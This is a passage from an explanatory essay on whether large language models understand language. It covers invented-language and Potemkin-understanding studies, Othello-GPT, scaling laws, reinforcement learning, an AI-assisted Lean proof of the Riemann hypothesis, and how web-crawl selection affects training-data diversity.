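In the second group, models had to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause and mark that verb with the ending "-qw". A second version of the rule added that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated to the real one. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that appear close together are usually related in meaning. The researchers used numerical representations of the verbs' meanings to measure how similar the two verbs were. All the models produced some double verbs, and for every model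 the pairs were less similar under the second version. The models also made many mistakes. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where the extra verb "sleep" is suitably irrelevant but the ending is on "loved".

The translation tasks had answer keys, which makes them the best evidence in the study. The first began with two sentences in an invented language A, meaning that Mary spoke to her mother and that her mother smiled. The first of them reads

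Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw

and the correct translation into language B is

Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary

To translate the sentence from language A into language B, a model has to move the verb from the end to the middle. It also has to replace the past ending "-qw" with "-jx", even though "-jx" marks the present in language A. Copying "-qw" would change the tense from past to future, because "-qw" marks the future in language B. Language B expresses family relations as time, so "Mary's mother" becomes "px" (she), "mqi" (before) and "Mary". The prompt's only example of this was John's grandfather, expressed as "he-before-before-John".

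All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. That is a low bar, since the answer shares "Mary" and the roots of both verbs with the question, and a model could beat random strings by copying them. The second translation task removes this problem, because the answer consists of digits and punctuation while the prompt spells its numbers out as words. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!- and the code breaks down like this:

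| Part of the answer | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 354 | pronoun + female + possession: "her" |
| 0 | space |
| 756 | parent + female + possession: "mother's" |
| 0 | space |
| 8 | "cat" |
| 0 | space |
| 95! | "to be" + past + positive feeling: "was happy" |
| - | end of sentence |

The digit 5 marks a female when it follows a pronoun or a word for a parent, and the past tense when it follows a verb. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the answer keys of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and it matched them exactly on some attempts. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama both had zero.

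Qwen's training data is very unlikely to have included the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, and it appeared in text about embroidery files and email links. To give an exact answer in a code that no one has used before, a model has to keep track of who owns the cat, and word co-occurrence in existing text isn't enough for that.

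The study also extends its conclusion to base models, but its evidence there is much weaker. The only base model it tested, Llama, showed no detectable success on the one task that blocks copying. The models that did best had all undergone extensive post-training, and the one that clearly performed best also wrote out intermediate steps before answering. This is consistent with the earlier point that the 2021 description fits base models better than assistants. Zimmerman and colleagues also admit that if "pattern" can mean a pattern at any level of abstraction, then everything their models did was pattern-matching. They reject only explanations that rely on patterns close to the surface.

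But they also found that surface form strongly affected performance, which fell as the required output looked less like English, even when the rule was simple. Most models did worse at writing a story in rare letter pairs, which has one main constraint, than at the double-verb tasks, which have two or three. The researchers suggest that models learn abstract relations but have trouble using them apart from the word forms in which they learned them.

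### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) described a similar gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled in a blank in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

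One argument is that exams designed for people may not show whether a language model understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions almost certainly understands it. If a model can answer the same questions and still make mistakes that no person would, its correct answers are much weaker evidence of understanding.

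Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it sort examples from non-examples, write its own examples, and edit text to fit the concept. The models got about 27% of the sorting answers wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They failed the writing and editing tasks about 40% of the time. They also sometimes rejected their own examples when shown them again.

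The surface-statistics claim would predict this result, because definitions of "ABAB" appear in the training text many times in nearly the same words, while applying the definition to a new poem requires more than recall. Wei and colleagues' planted test questions also support this claim, since models could answer them only in the format they had learned. But the models were right far more often than they would have been by guessing, which would not be true of a system that had only memorised definitions. People can also define a concept and misapply it, though Mancoridis and colleagues would reasonably reply that a person who has just explained a rhyme scheme rarely fills in a word they can hear doesn't rhyme. The failure rates show that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were uneven, but not whether their correct answers came from a shallow pattern or from a real representation that they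 sometimes failed to use.

### What a world model would show about meaning

Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Othello-GPT is a direct counterexample to the inference behind that sentence, at least for a very small world, because it learned to represent the board from training data that contained only moves. The Texas features in Claude are a modest example from a model trained on real text.

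None of this evidence counts against Bender and Koller's version of the no-meaning claim, which ties meaning to what speakers intend. The 20 million random games had no players, so the moves had no intentions behind them for the network to learn. The network recovered the state that the moves produce, which is different from an intention behind them.

That state does bear, though, on their argument that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does when it runs. A list of Othello moves is rather like a program, and the board is the result of running it. Othello-GPT learned to compute the board from lists of moves alone, because the next moves depended on it. Real code offers similar indirect evidence wherever a later line makes sense only if an earlier one had a certain effect.

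Another question is what such a representation is about. Li and colleagues could label the network's states "black" and "white" because they knew that the lists came from Othello. The same states would fit a game played with coins that turn from heads to tails, and nothing in the network determines which game they represent. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the answer depends on the history that gave those states their function. Piantadosi and Hill would already count the network's internal relations as a kind of meaning. For them, the experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude are therefore evidence about meaning itself, and the confused map of Manhattan is evidence of a partly mistaken concept. People also have partly mistaken concepts, and many good drivers would draw a poor map of their own city.

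## How do defenders of scaling answer, and what do the models' achievements show?

Defenders of scaling have pointed out that models predict text more accurately as they grow, and have argued that accurate prediction requires understanding. By late 2026 they could also point to the models' achievements, including a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of their arguments have not relied on what goes on inside a network.

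### The scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues put numbers on the benefits of size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured each model's loss, which is its average penalty per token on text it had not seen. When a model had enough text and enough training, its loss fell with its size according to a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by

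2^−0.076 ≈ 0.949

which is a cut of about 5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, so doubling the text cuts the loss by about 6%.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.02 for a model with MegatronLM's 8.3 billion parameters and about 1.60 for one with GPT-3's 175 billion. Making the model 21 times larger therefore lowers the loss only about as much as narrowing an even choice among seven or eight tokens to an even choice among five.

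The returns were small but unusually predictable, so a company could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra computation mainly to train larger models, without dramatic increases in training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local fits to experiments because the slope differs from one setting to another. Its version also includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The 2020 formula has no floor, so with enough parameters the loss would reach zero. That is impossible for real text because a writer can nearly always continue a sentence in more than one way.

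A scaling law describes only how well models predict text. Bender and colleagues could have accepted every figure in it and replied that larger models were only getting better at linguistic form. Defenders of scaling therefore need a reason to think that understanding comes with better prediction.

### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in interviews in 2023 that predicting text well means understanding the reality that produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off on the last page, just as the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the next word, a reader has to have followed the clues. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, similarly argued that nobody can predict the next word really accurately without understanding what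 came before it. Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with astronomers, who inferred gravity from the moon's movements, is a version of the same idea.

The argument is persuasive about a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect, and "well enough" is doing a lot of work. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that guesses evenly among the suspects pays a penalty of

−ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3

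on the murderer's name, while a model that has solved the case pays almost nothing. Spread over the whole novel, the difference is 0.000023 per token. Doubling the size of GPT-3 would lower its loss by about 0.08 per token according to the 2020 formula, over 3,000 times as much. A model could earn that improvement from spelling, style and common phrases without getting any better at solving murders. The same arithmetic also works against the sceptics, since a model could learn to solve murders and its average loss would hardly move.

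A real model that followed the plot would also predict many other words slightly better, so the example understates how much understanding improves prediction. But networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes predicted very well with a muddled map of the city, and networks trained on planetary orbits did so without learning the law of gravity. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction can also produce a proper model of the situation. The outcome seems to depend on the training data and on whether a simpler method would be enough.

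A further complication is that the people who wrote the text make mistakes. If a careless novelist has the wrong person arrested, the best prediction is the wrong person. A good predictor of text has to model writers first, and the world only as far as writers describe it. This brings Sutskever's argument very close to Bender and Koller's, because they said a model could not learn from form what a writer wants to convey. If Sutskever is right, a good enough model would have learned a great deal about other people's communicative intents, but it wouldn't follow that the model had any of its own.

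### Are people stochastic parrots too?

Sam Altman's tweet that he and his readers are all stochastic parrots implies an argument. People also learn language largely from what others say, and their brains also predict upcoming words, yet nobody concludes that people understand nothing. So the fact that a system learned from other people's words and works by prediction can't be enough to show that it understands nothing.

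Altman's tweet works against the common inference from "it only predicts the next word" to "it can't understand". Describing a brain as cells that fire when other cells fire would also leave out understanding. The tweet is much less effective against Bender and Koller, who argued about what a learner has to learn from. A child, for example, hears "ball" while someone is holding a ball and wants the child to look at it. To answer them, Altman would have to show that people could learn what words mean from form alone, and the studies of children and foreign television suggest that they generally don't.

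Bender replied that Altman's comparison dehumanises people. This is a moral objection and doesn't show that the comparison is false, but it does identify a weakness. Altman may have made people and models seem equal by rating people too low, and he gave no reason to rate the models more highly.

### Is "next-word predictor" still accurate?

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that critics misdescribe language models. Her article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), attacks a 2025 Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper, which said that language models write by making informed guesses about which word is likely to come next. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but leave educated readers with the wrong idea.

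To show the difference, Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented politician, described as the first president to resign under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model continued the text as a story and described the papers of a dead Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot at least attempts the verse. Piper attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots to the training that follows the prediction stage.

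A reader replied in the comments that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader argued that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all of the information is already in the base model. The details of reinforcement learning partly support both positions.

In pretraining, the right answer is whichever token the writer put next. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, there is no writer to imitate. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a sum or a programming task, and has it write several attempts. A program then checks whether each attempt reached the right number or passed the tests. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed ones less so. In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

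(r − r̄) × ∇ log P(attempt | problem)

where r is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, r̄ is the average of r over all the attempts, and ∇ log P is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more probable. If two attempts out of eight pass, r̄ is 0.25. The two that passed get a weight of +0.75 each and the six that failed get −0.25.

An attempt can succeed even if it looks like nothing anyone has ever written, because the feedback comes from running the program or comparing the number with the correct answer. After a lot of this training, the model still gives every possible next token a probability, so the commenter is right about the mechanism. But those probabilities now reflect which steps have led to answers that passed, rather than what some writer would put next, so "predictor" is a misleading word for the model.

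The commenter is also right that the base model matters. If a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts will all fail more than 99% of the time. Then r and r̄ are both zero, and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning can only build on abilities the model already has in some form, and GPT-2 had few of them. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak model, and choosing it exaggerates the contrast. GPT-3 was also a base model, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few worked examples.

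Piper also argues, less convincingly, that a chatbot can't just be producing likely text because it can write deliberately surprising text on request. But the probabilities depend on the prompt. A surprising sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one, so even a pure text predictor might supply it.

Bender and Koller's Java example depended on the model never seeing any code run. A model trained on whether its programs pass their tests does have evidence from running code, so by their own definition of a program's meaning, it has some access to what programs mean. This argument is harder to extend to English, because no automated test can establish what a speaker wanted by saying "Open the window!"

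### The 2025 debate

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises a March 2025 debate on these questions between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Bubeck had earlier led a Microsoft study of GPT-4 titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The moderator asked whether language models really understand or just mimic their training data.

Bender answered that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its users make sense of it. She said the claim that such a system understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can check while companies hide the training data. In her view, text that looks like reasoning shows only how closely the system models that data.

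Bubeck disagreed with Bender less than the billing suggested. He described the models' progress from school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone, but he agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding. He said that one can judge it only by talking to the system and probing how deep it can go. He also called understanding something "in the eye of the beholder" and suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them to understand more. This concedes much to Bender, who can reply that she had also located the understanding in the beholder.

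Her point about hidden data was the strongest either of them made. Someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether it solved a problem or repeated a solution from its training data. For the same reason, the searches for copied text reported earlier had to use public web pages as a stand-in for the training data. One way around this is to give a model a problem that nobody has solved.

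Bubeck also said that language models might produce breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept these results until humans could fully understand them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By the time of the Riemann proof, AI had been solving problems of this kind for six months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October it released hundreds of results in one day. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis still seemed far off. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported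 on an earlier paper by Claude that made progress on the distribution of prime numbers but none on the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum

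ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the exact statement that Alpöge and Claude proved. In ordinary notation it is:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what this means for prime numbers by comparing them with a random model. In the model, each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n is very close to the model's average, with an error not much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the model gives about 78,630 primes on average and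 the true number is 78,498. The error is about 130, while √n is 1,000. The proof guarantees that the error stays within this kind of bound however large n is. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

#### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody needed to read the code, which was too long to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after four checks.

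The statement had to be right, because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would not be enough. It came from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The theorem at the end of the code had to match the one in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it did. Several proof checkers by different programmers also had to accept every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland also found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption was hidden in the 17 million lines of code.

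Aaronson wrote his post before these checks were finished and mentioned that old bugs had let Lean accept proofs that 0 = 1, but he bet that the proof would stand. Nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with Lean code, while several AI results without it had failed.

#### What the human did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques from a simpler "toy" problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

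He gives one example of what Claude added. An existing proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler number system depends on how many times over a function is zero at a point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude and Alpöge imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum that covers the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

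Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft proof of more than 900 pages without using AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz says the draft takes a distinct approach and is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

### How sceptics and enthusiasts read the proof

Aaronson's title was ironic, and he had to add a note at the top of the post after readers scolded him for insulting the systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. The joke relies on the conclusion most people drew from the proof, that a label for mindless repetition can't be right for a system that can produce one.

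The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result amazing but thought people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that an exceptional mathematician had steered the work over several months, and judged that current AI could not have done it alone. He also pointed to the role of Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over many years, and Lean, which can check with certainty whether a step is correct. Biology and business have nothing comparable to either tool. He compared the proof with the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a great feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

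The point about tools is a good one, and it fits with reinforcement learning, where a developer can reward answers for being correct only if something can check them. An AI that can prove theorems won't necessarily be good at planning a wedding, to use Williams's example. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because IBM's machine could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also, as Piper describes, fixed a crashing video game from a screenshot of the error message. Marcus added that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's letter describes several, although other mathematicians had not yet had time to work out how much in them was new.

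The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share with each other. A proof is special because people can in principle go through the argument themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. The proofs in journals are full of gaps and small mistakes, but they contain the ideas that make a theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede think a vast formal proof, though correct, lacks what mathematicians chiefly want because it contains no ideas that anyone can take in.

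This objection concerns how little people have learned from the proof so far, and part of it may not last. Alpöge expects mathematicians to greatly simplify the argument soon. Bubeck's prediction seems wrong in one respect, because the Lean community accepted the result within a day without understanding it. Aaronson agrees with De Toffoli and Duede about what is still missing. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

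### Which claims does the proof count against?

The proof is a very clear counterexample to the copying claim. The model's training text may have contained every technique it uses, but could not have contained the proof itself, which did not yet exist. Masullo's unfinished draft takes a different approach.

It also counts heavily against the surface-statistics claim, though Lean's role complicates this. Lean only checks whether a step is valid, not whether it leads anywhere. At any point in an argument there are endlessly many valid steps, such as x = x, and almost all of them are useless. Something has to choose a direction, and filtering doesn't do that. This answers a sceptic who credits Lean with the real work and argues that a program stringing together plausible lines will eventually produce a proof if every line that fails is thrown away. Alpöge supplied some of the direction himself,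 so Marcus is right to insist on his part in it. But Claude chose √X links, and no pattern of words in earlier texts would plausibly have suggested that choice, because nobody had written about such a chain for this purpose.

The proof can't show how Claude represented the mathematics. Finding that out would require the kind of intervention that researchers have used on smaller problems. The proof also isn't direct evidence about base models, since Claude had been through extensive post-training.

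The claim that readers supply the meaning they find in a model's text holds up less well than one might expect, and De Toffoli and Duede's complaint helps to show why. If the claim were right, a text that nobody can read should be worth little, yet almost nobody has read this proof and it is still correct. The checkers don't imagine an author behind the words, so a generous reader can't have supplied the proof's validity. People may still be wrong to picture a mind behind Claude's more conversational output.

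Bender's remark in 2024 that a useful or true result from a language model comes about "by chance" does not survive, if she meant it as a statement about performance. The chance of stumbling on 17 million correct lines is negligible. If each line had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all of them would be right with a probability of

0.999^17,000,000 ≈ 10^−7,387

The no-meaning claim is the one that the proof hardly affects. Bender and Koller tie meaning to what speakers want to convey, and a system could in principle derive a theorem without wanting to convey anything. Lean checks proofs, and nobody thinks it understands them. Bender would add that no demonstration can refute a description. Someone who follows Piantadosi and Hill will draw the opposite conclusion, and their view is most attractive in mathematics. Knowing what "prime number" means seems to consist mostly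 in knowing how it relates to other mathematical ideas, and a system that can use those relations to prove the Riemann hypothesis has plainly mastered a lot of them. So the proof makes it more important to know which theory of meaning is right, but it can't settle the question.

### How much of the progress came from scale?

These models are larger than those of 2020, but developers also train them differently, so their achievements are not necessarily evidence for scaling. Jared Kaplan, who did much to start the argument and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026,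 including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

That is less than outsiders had assumed, but it is not small. The usual estimate for a model's training is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

so a model just under Anthropic's figure could still have used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Kaplan himself still described computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

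He also compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, so they cannot be compared with the 2020 figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
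| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. They predict text hardly any better than GPT-4o, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, which was mainly an attempt to scale up pretraining, predicts text clearly better than the other three and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical text-prediction losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from tests with different settings, so the three-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet may mean little, but the settings are much less likely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

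Larger-scale pretraining did make models more capable, but reinforcement learning added at least as much in these cases without improving their prediction of text. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument as an explanation of recent progress, because much of the ability came from training that was not about prediction. It is equally a problem for the view that progress would stop when the returns from larger models ran down. Loss also seems able to fall faster without a matching rise in ability. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

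The timing also points to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separated the trend by company and found that the pace of progress about doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but not until late 2025 at Anthropic. This would make sense if each company's progress sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. But two changes of pace are limited evidence, and others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI that helps with the research.

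Nobody can divide the credit exactly between scale and algorithms, because they depend on each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", the sparse design of models such as Switch-C. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only on small models would find it barely worth using. The fourfold gain comes from the algorithm but depends on the scale of the larger run.

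## Why would a larger crawl of the web not be a more diverse one?

Under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", Bender and colleagues argued that we cannot assume a very large sample of the internet represents how people in general see the world. They accepted that the internet is large and varied, but pointed out that people's words pass through several stages of selection before a model learns from them. They thought every stage favoured people whose views were already dominant.

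A larger crawl of the web may well be more diverse than a smaller one, but its size doesn't guarantee that.

### From people to training text

Younger people and people in developed countries have better access to the internet, so they write a disproportionate share of it. The choice of sites skews the sample further. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from the discussion site Reddit. According to the course notes for Stanford CS324, it kept the pages whose links had earned at least three "karma", the points that users award one another. Bender and colleagues cited a 2016 survey in which 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. They also cited then-recent surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors.

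These figures are old, and they describe two different kinds of influence. Wikipedia's editors write its articles, whereas Reddit's users only chose which pages GPT-2 would learn from, and a 20-year-old man can link to an article by a 70-year-old woman. Still, those users were a small group. Only 4% of US adults used Reddit, according to the source of the Reddit figures, Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*.

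Some people join a site and then leave because of harassment. Bender and colleagues cited research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. The targets of harassment included domestic abuse victims, sex workers, immigrants and disabled people. Those who stay shape the site to suit themselves, which makes it less welcoming to everyone else.

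People who leave may set up their own sites, but a crawler finds pages by following links and is likely to miss a site that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older people who blog about age discrimination. A model trained on their blogs could learn a good deal about ageism.

Filters then remove most of what the crawler has found. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled the ones Reddit users had linked to, so these users' tastes influenced the selection even of pages they had never seen. Google trained Switch-C on a corpus called C4, whose makers had discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". Most of these words relate to sex, and one is "twink", a slang term for a young gay man, so the rule removed pages that gay people had written for one another as well as pornography. Later audits have measured what such filters remove by mistake,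 but Bender and colleagues did not have these measurements in 2021.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training text than in the general population. This goes further than its evidence, which is mostly about who takes part online rather than what they write. A young and male user base doesn't necessarily hold dominant or right-wing views. Pew found that 47% of people who got news on Reddit called themselves liberal and 13% conservative. Establishing the conclusion would require counting such views in a corpus and comparing the result with a survey of the population. The argument that selection can exclude some people's text doesn't depend on this conclusion.

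### How small losses multiply

Suppose people could write 100 million pages, and one group would write 20 million of them. The group is less likely to be online and stay there, its sites have fewer links, and its pages look less like the filter's model of good text. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Stage | Kept from the group | Kept from everyone else | Group's pages | Everyone else's pages | Group's share |
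|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential text | – | – | 20 million | 80 million | 20% |
| Participation | 30% | 60% | 6 million | 48 million | 11.1% |
| Crawling | 40% | 50% | 2.4 million | 24 million | 9.1% |
| Filtering | 35% | 50% | 0.84 million | 12 million | 6.5% |

The group ends up with about a third of its original share, although neither the crawler nor the filter treats it very differently from everyone else. The disadvantages multiply:

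(20 / 80) × (30 / 60) × (40 / 50) × (35 / 50) = 0.07

The corpus therefore has seven of the group's pages for every hundred from everyone else, which is 6.5% of the total.

Suppose the web and the crawl both grow to ten times their size while the percentages stay the same. The corpus then has 8.4 million pages from the group and 120 million from everyone else. The group's share is still 6.5%, because it does not depend on the total amount of text.

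A larger crawl could also change the percentages. A crawler that found every page would reach the blogs with few links, and the group's share would rise to 8%. Developers with enough computing power might also stop filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, and one that only selected English kept 28.2%. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. The researchers estimated that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 10,000 times the ceiling Anthropic disclosed for the computation used by most of its 2026 models, so developers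 are likely to keep filtering for some time.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted mainly English text and did not study diversity, but their result suggests that the commercial reason for filtering may weaken as models grow. With an exhaustive crawl and no filter, the group in the example would have 11.1% of the corpus. A larger crawl could not bring that share back to 20%, because the missing pages were never written.

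### Coverage, proportion and default output

"Diversity" can refer to three properties here. Coverage is whether a group, language or view appears in the data, and in what absolute amount. Proportion is its share of the data. Default output is what a model generates when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective.

A small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text. Only 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, but 7% of 570 GB is about 40 GB, two and a half times as much text as BERT had in total. That text was divided among many languages, so some of them may have had very little.

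A model's default output can be narrower than either figure suggests. Suppose the group in the example would answer some question one way and everyone else another way, and a model has learned these answers in proportion to the pages. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it will give the group's answer about 6.5% of the time. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will never give the group's, even though it was trained on 840,000 pages of the group's writing. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) makes the same point about a formal setting in which a program sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. The program can succeed while using only a small part of the language, because the test is whether each new example is valid. Post-training can shift the default again, so only tests of a model's answers can show how varied they are.

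### Is size the problem?

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021), a researcher in language processing, endorsed most of the paper but objected to its focus on model size. He argued that a small model can also learn from bad text and be just as racist as a large one, and he worried that calling models "too big" would persuade people that small ones were safe. After Gebru replied that the paper counted the amount of data as part of a model's size, Goldberg added that it had shown only that size "is not enough", not that size does harm. He argued that a large amount of good data should be no worse than a small amount.

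He is right about diversity. The group's share in the example is 6.5% at both sizes, so the problem is the selection. But he overlooked the paper's point about documentation, which is a reason to think a dataset can be too big. This is an argument about oversight, and it would apply even to a perfectly representative corpus.

Roman Werpachowski, commenting on Goldberg's essay, made a stronger point in favour of size, which is that small datasets can leave small groups out altogether. His example was a German credit dataset with 1,000 entries, which researchers often use to study fairness. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany. Out of a population of roughly 83 million, a random sample of 1,000 people would contain on average

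1,000 × 60,000 / 83,000,000 ≈ 0.7

A small random sample would contain too few Sorbs for researchers to study whether banks treat them fairly. A random sample of a million people would contain about 720, which is enough, though the proportion is the same.

If a model needs a certain amount of text to learn something, a larger crawl can help a group even when the group's share stays the same. Suppose learning a dialect takes five million pages. The group in the example falls short with 0.84 million but has enough with 8.4 million. Real thresholds vary enormously. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) cites an experiment in which the model RoBERTa learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens, but still struggled after 30 billion with the rules that make a question like "What did you meet the man who bought?" ungrammatical. More text helps a model learn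 rare things, but the amount needed can be very large.

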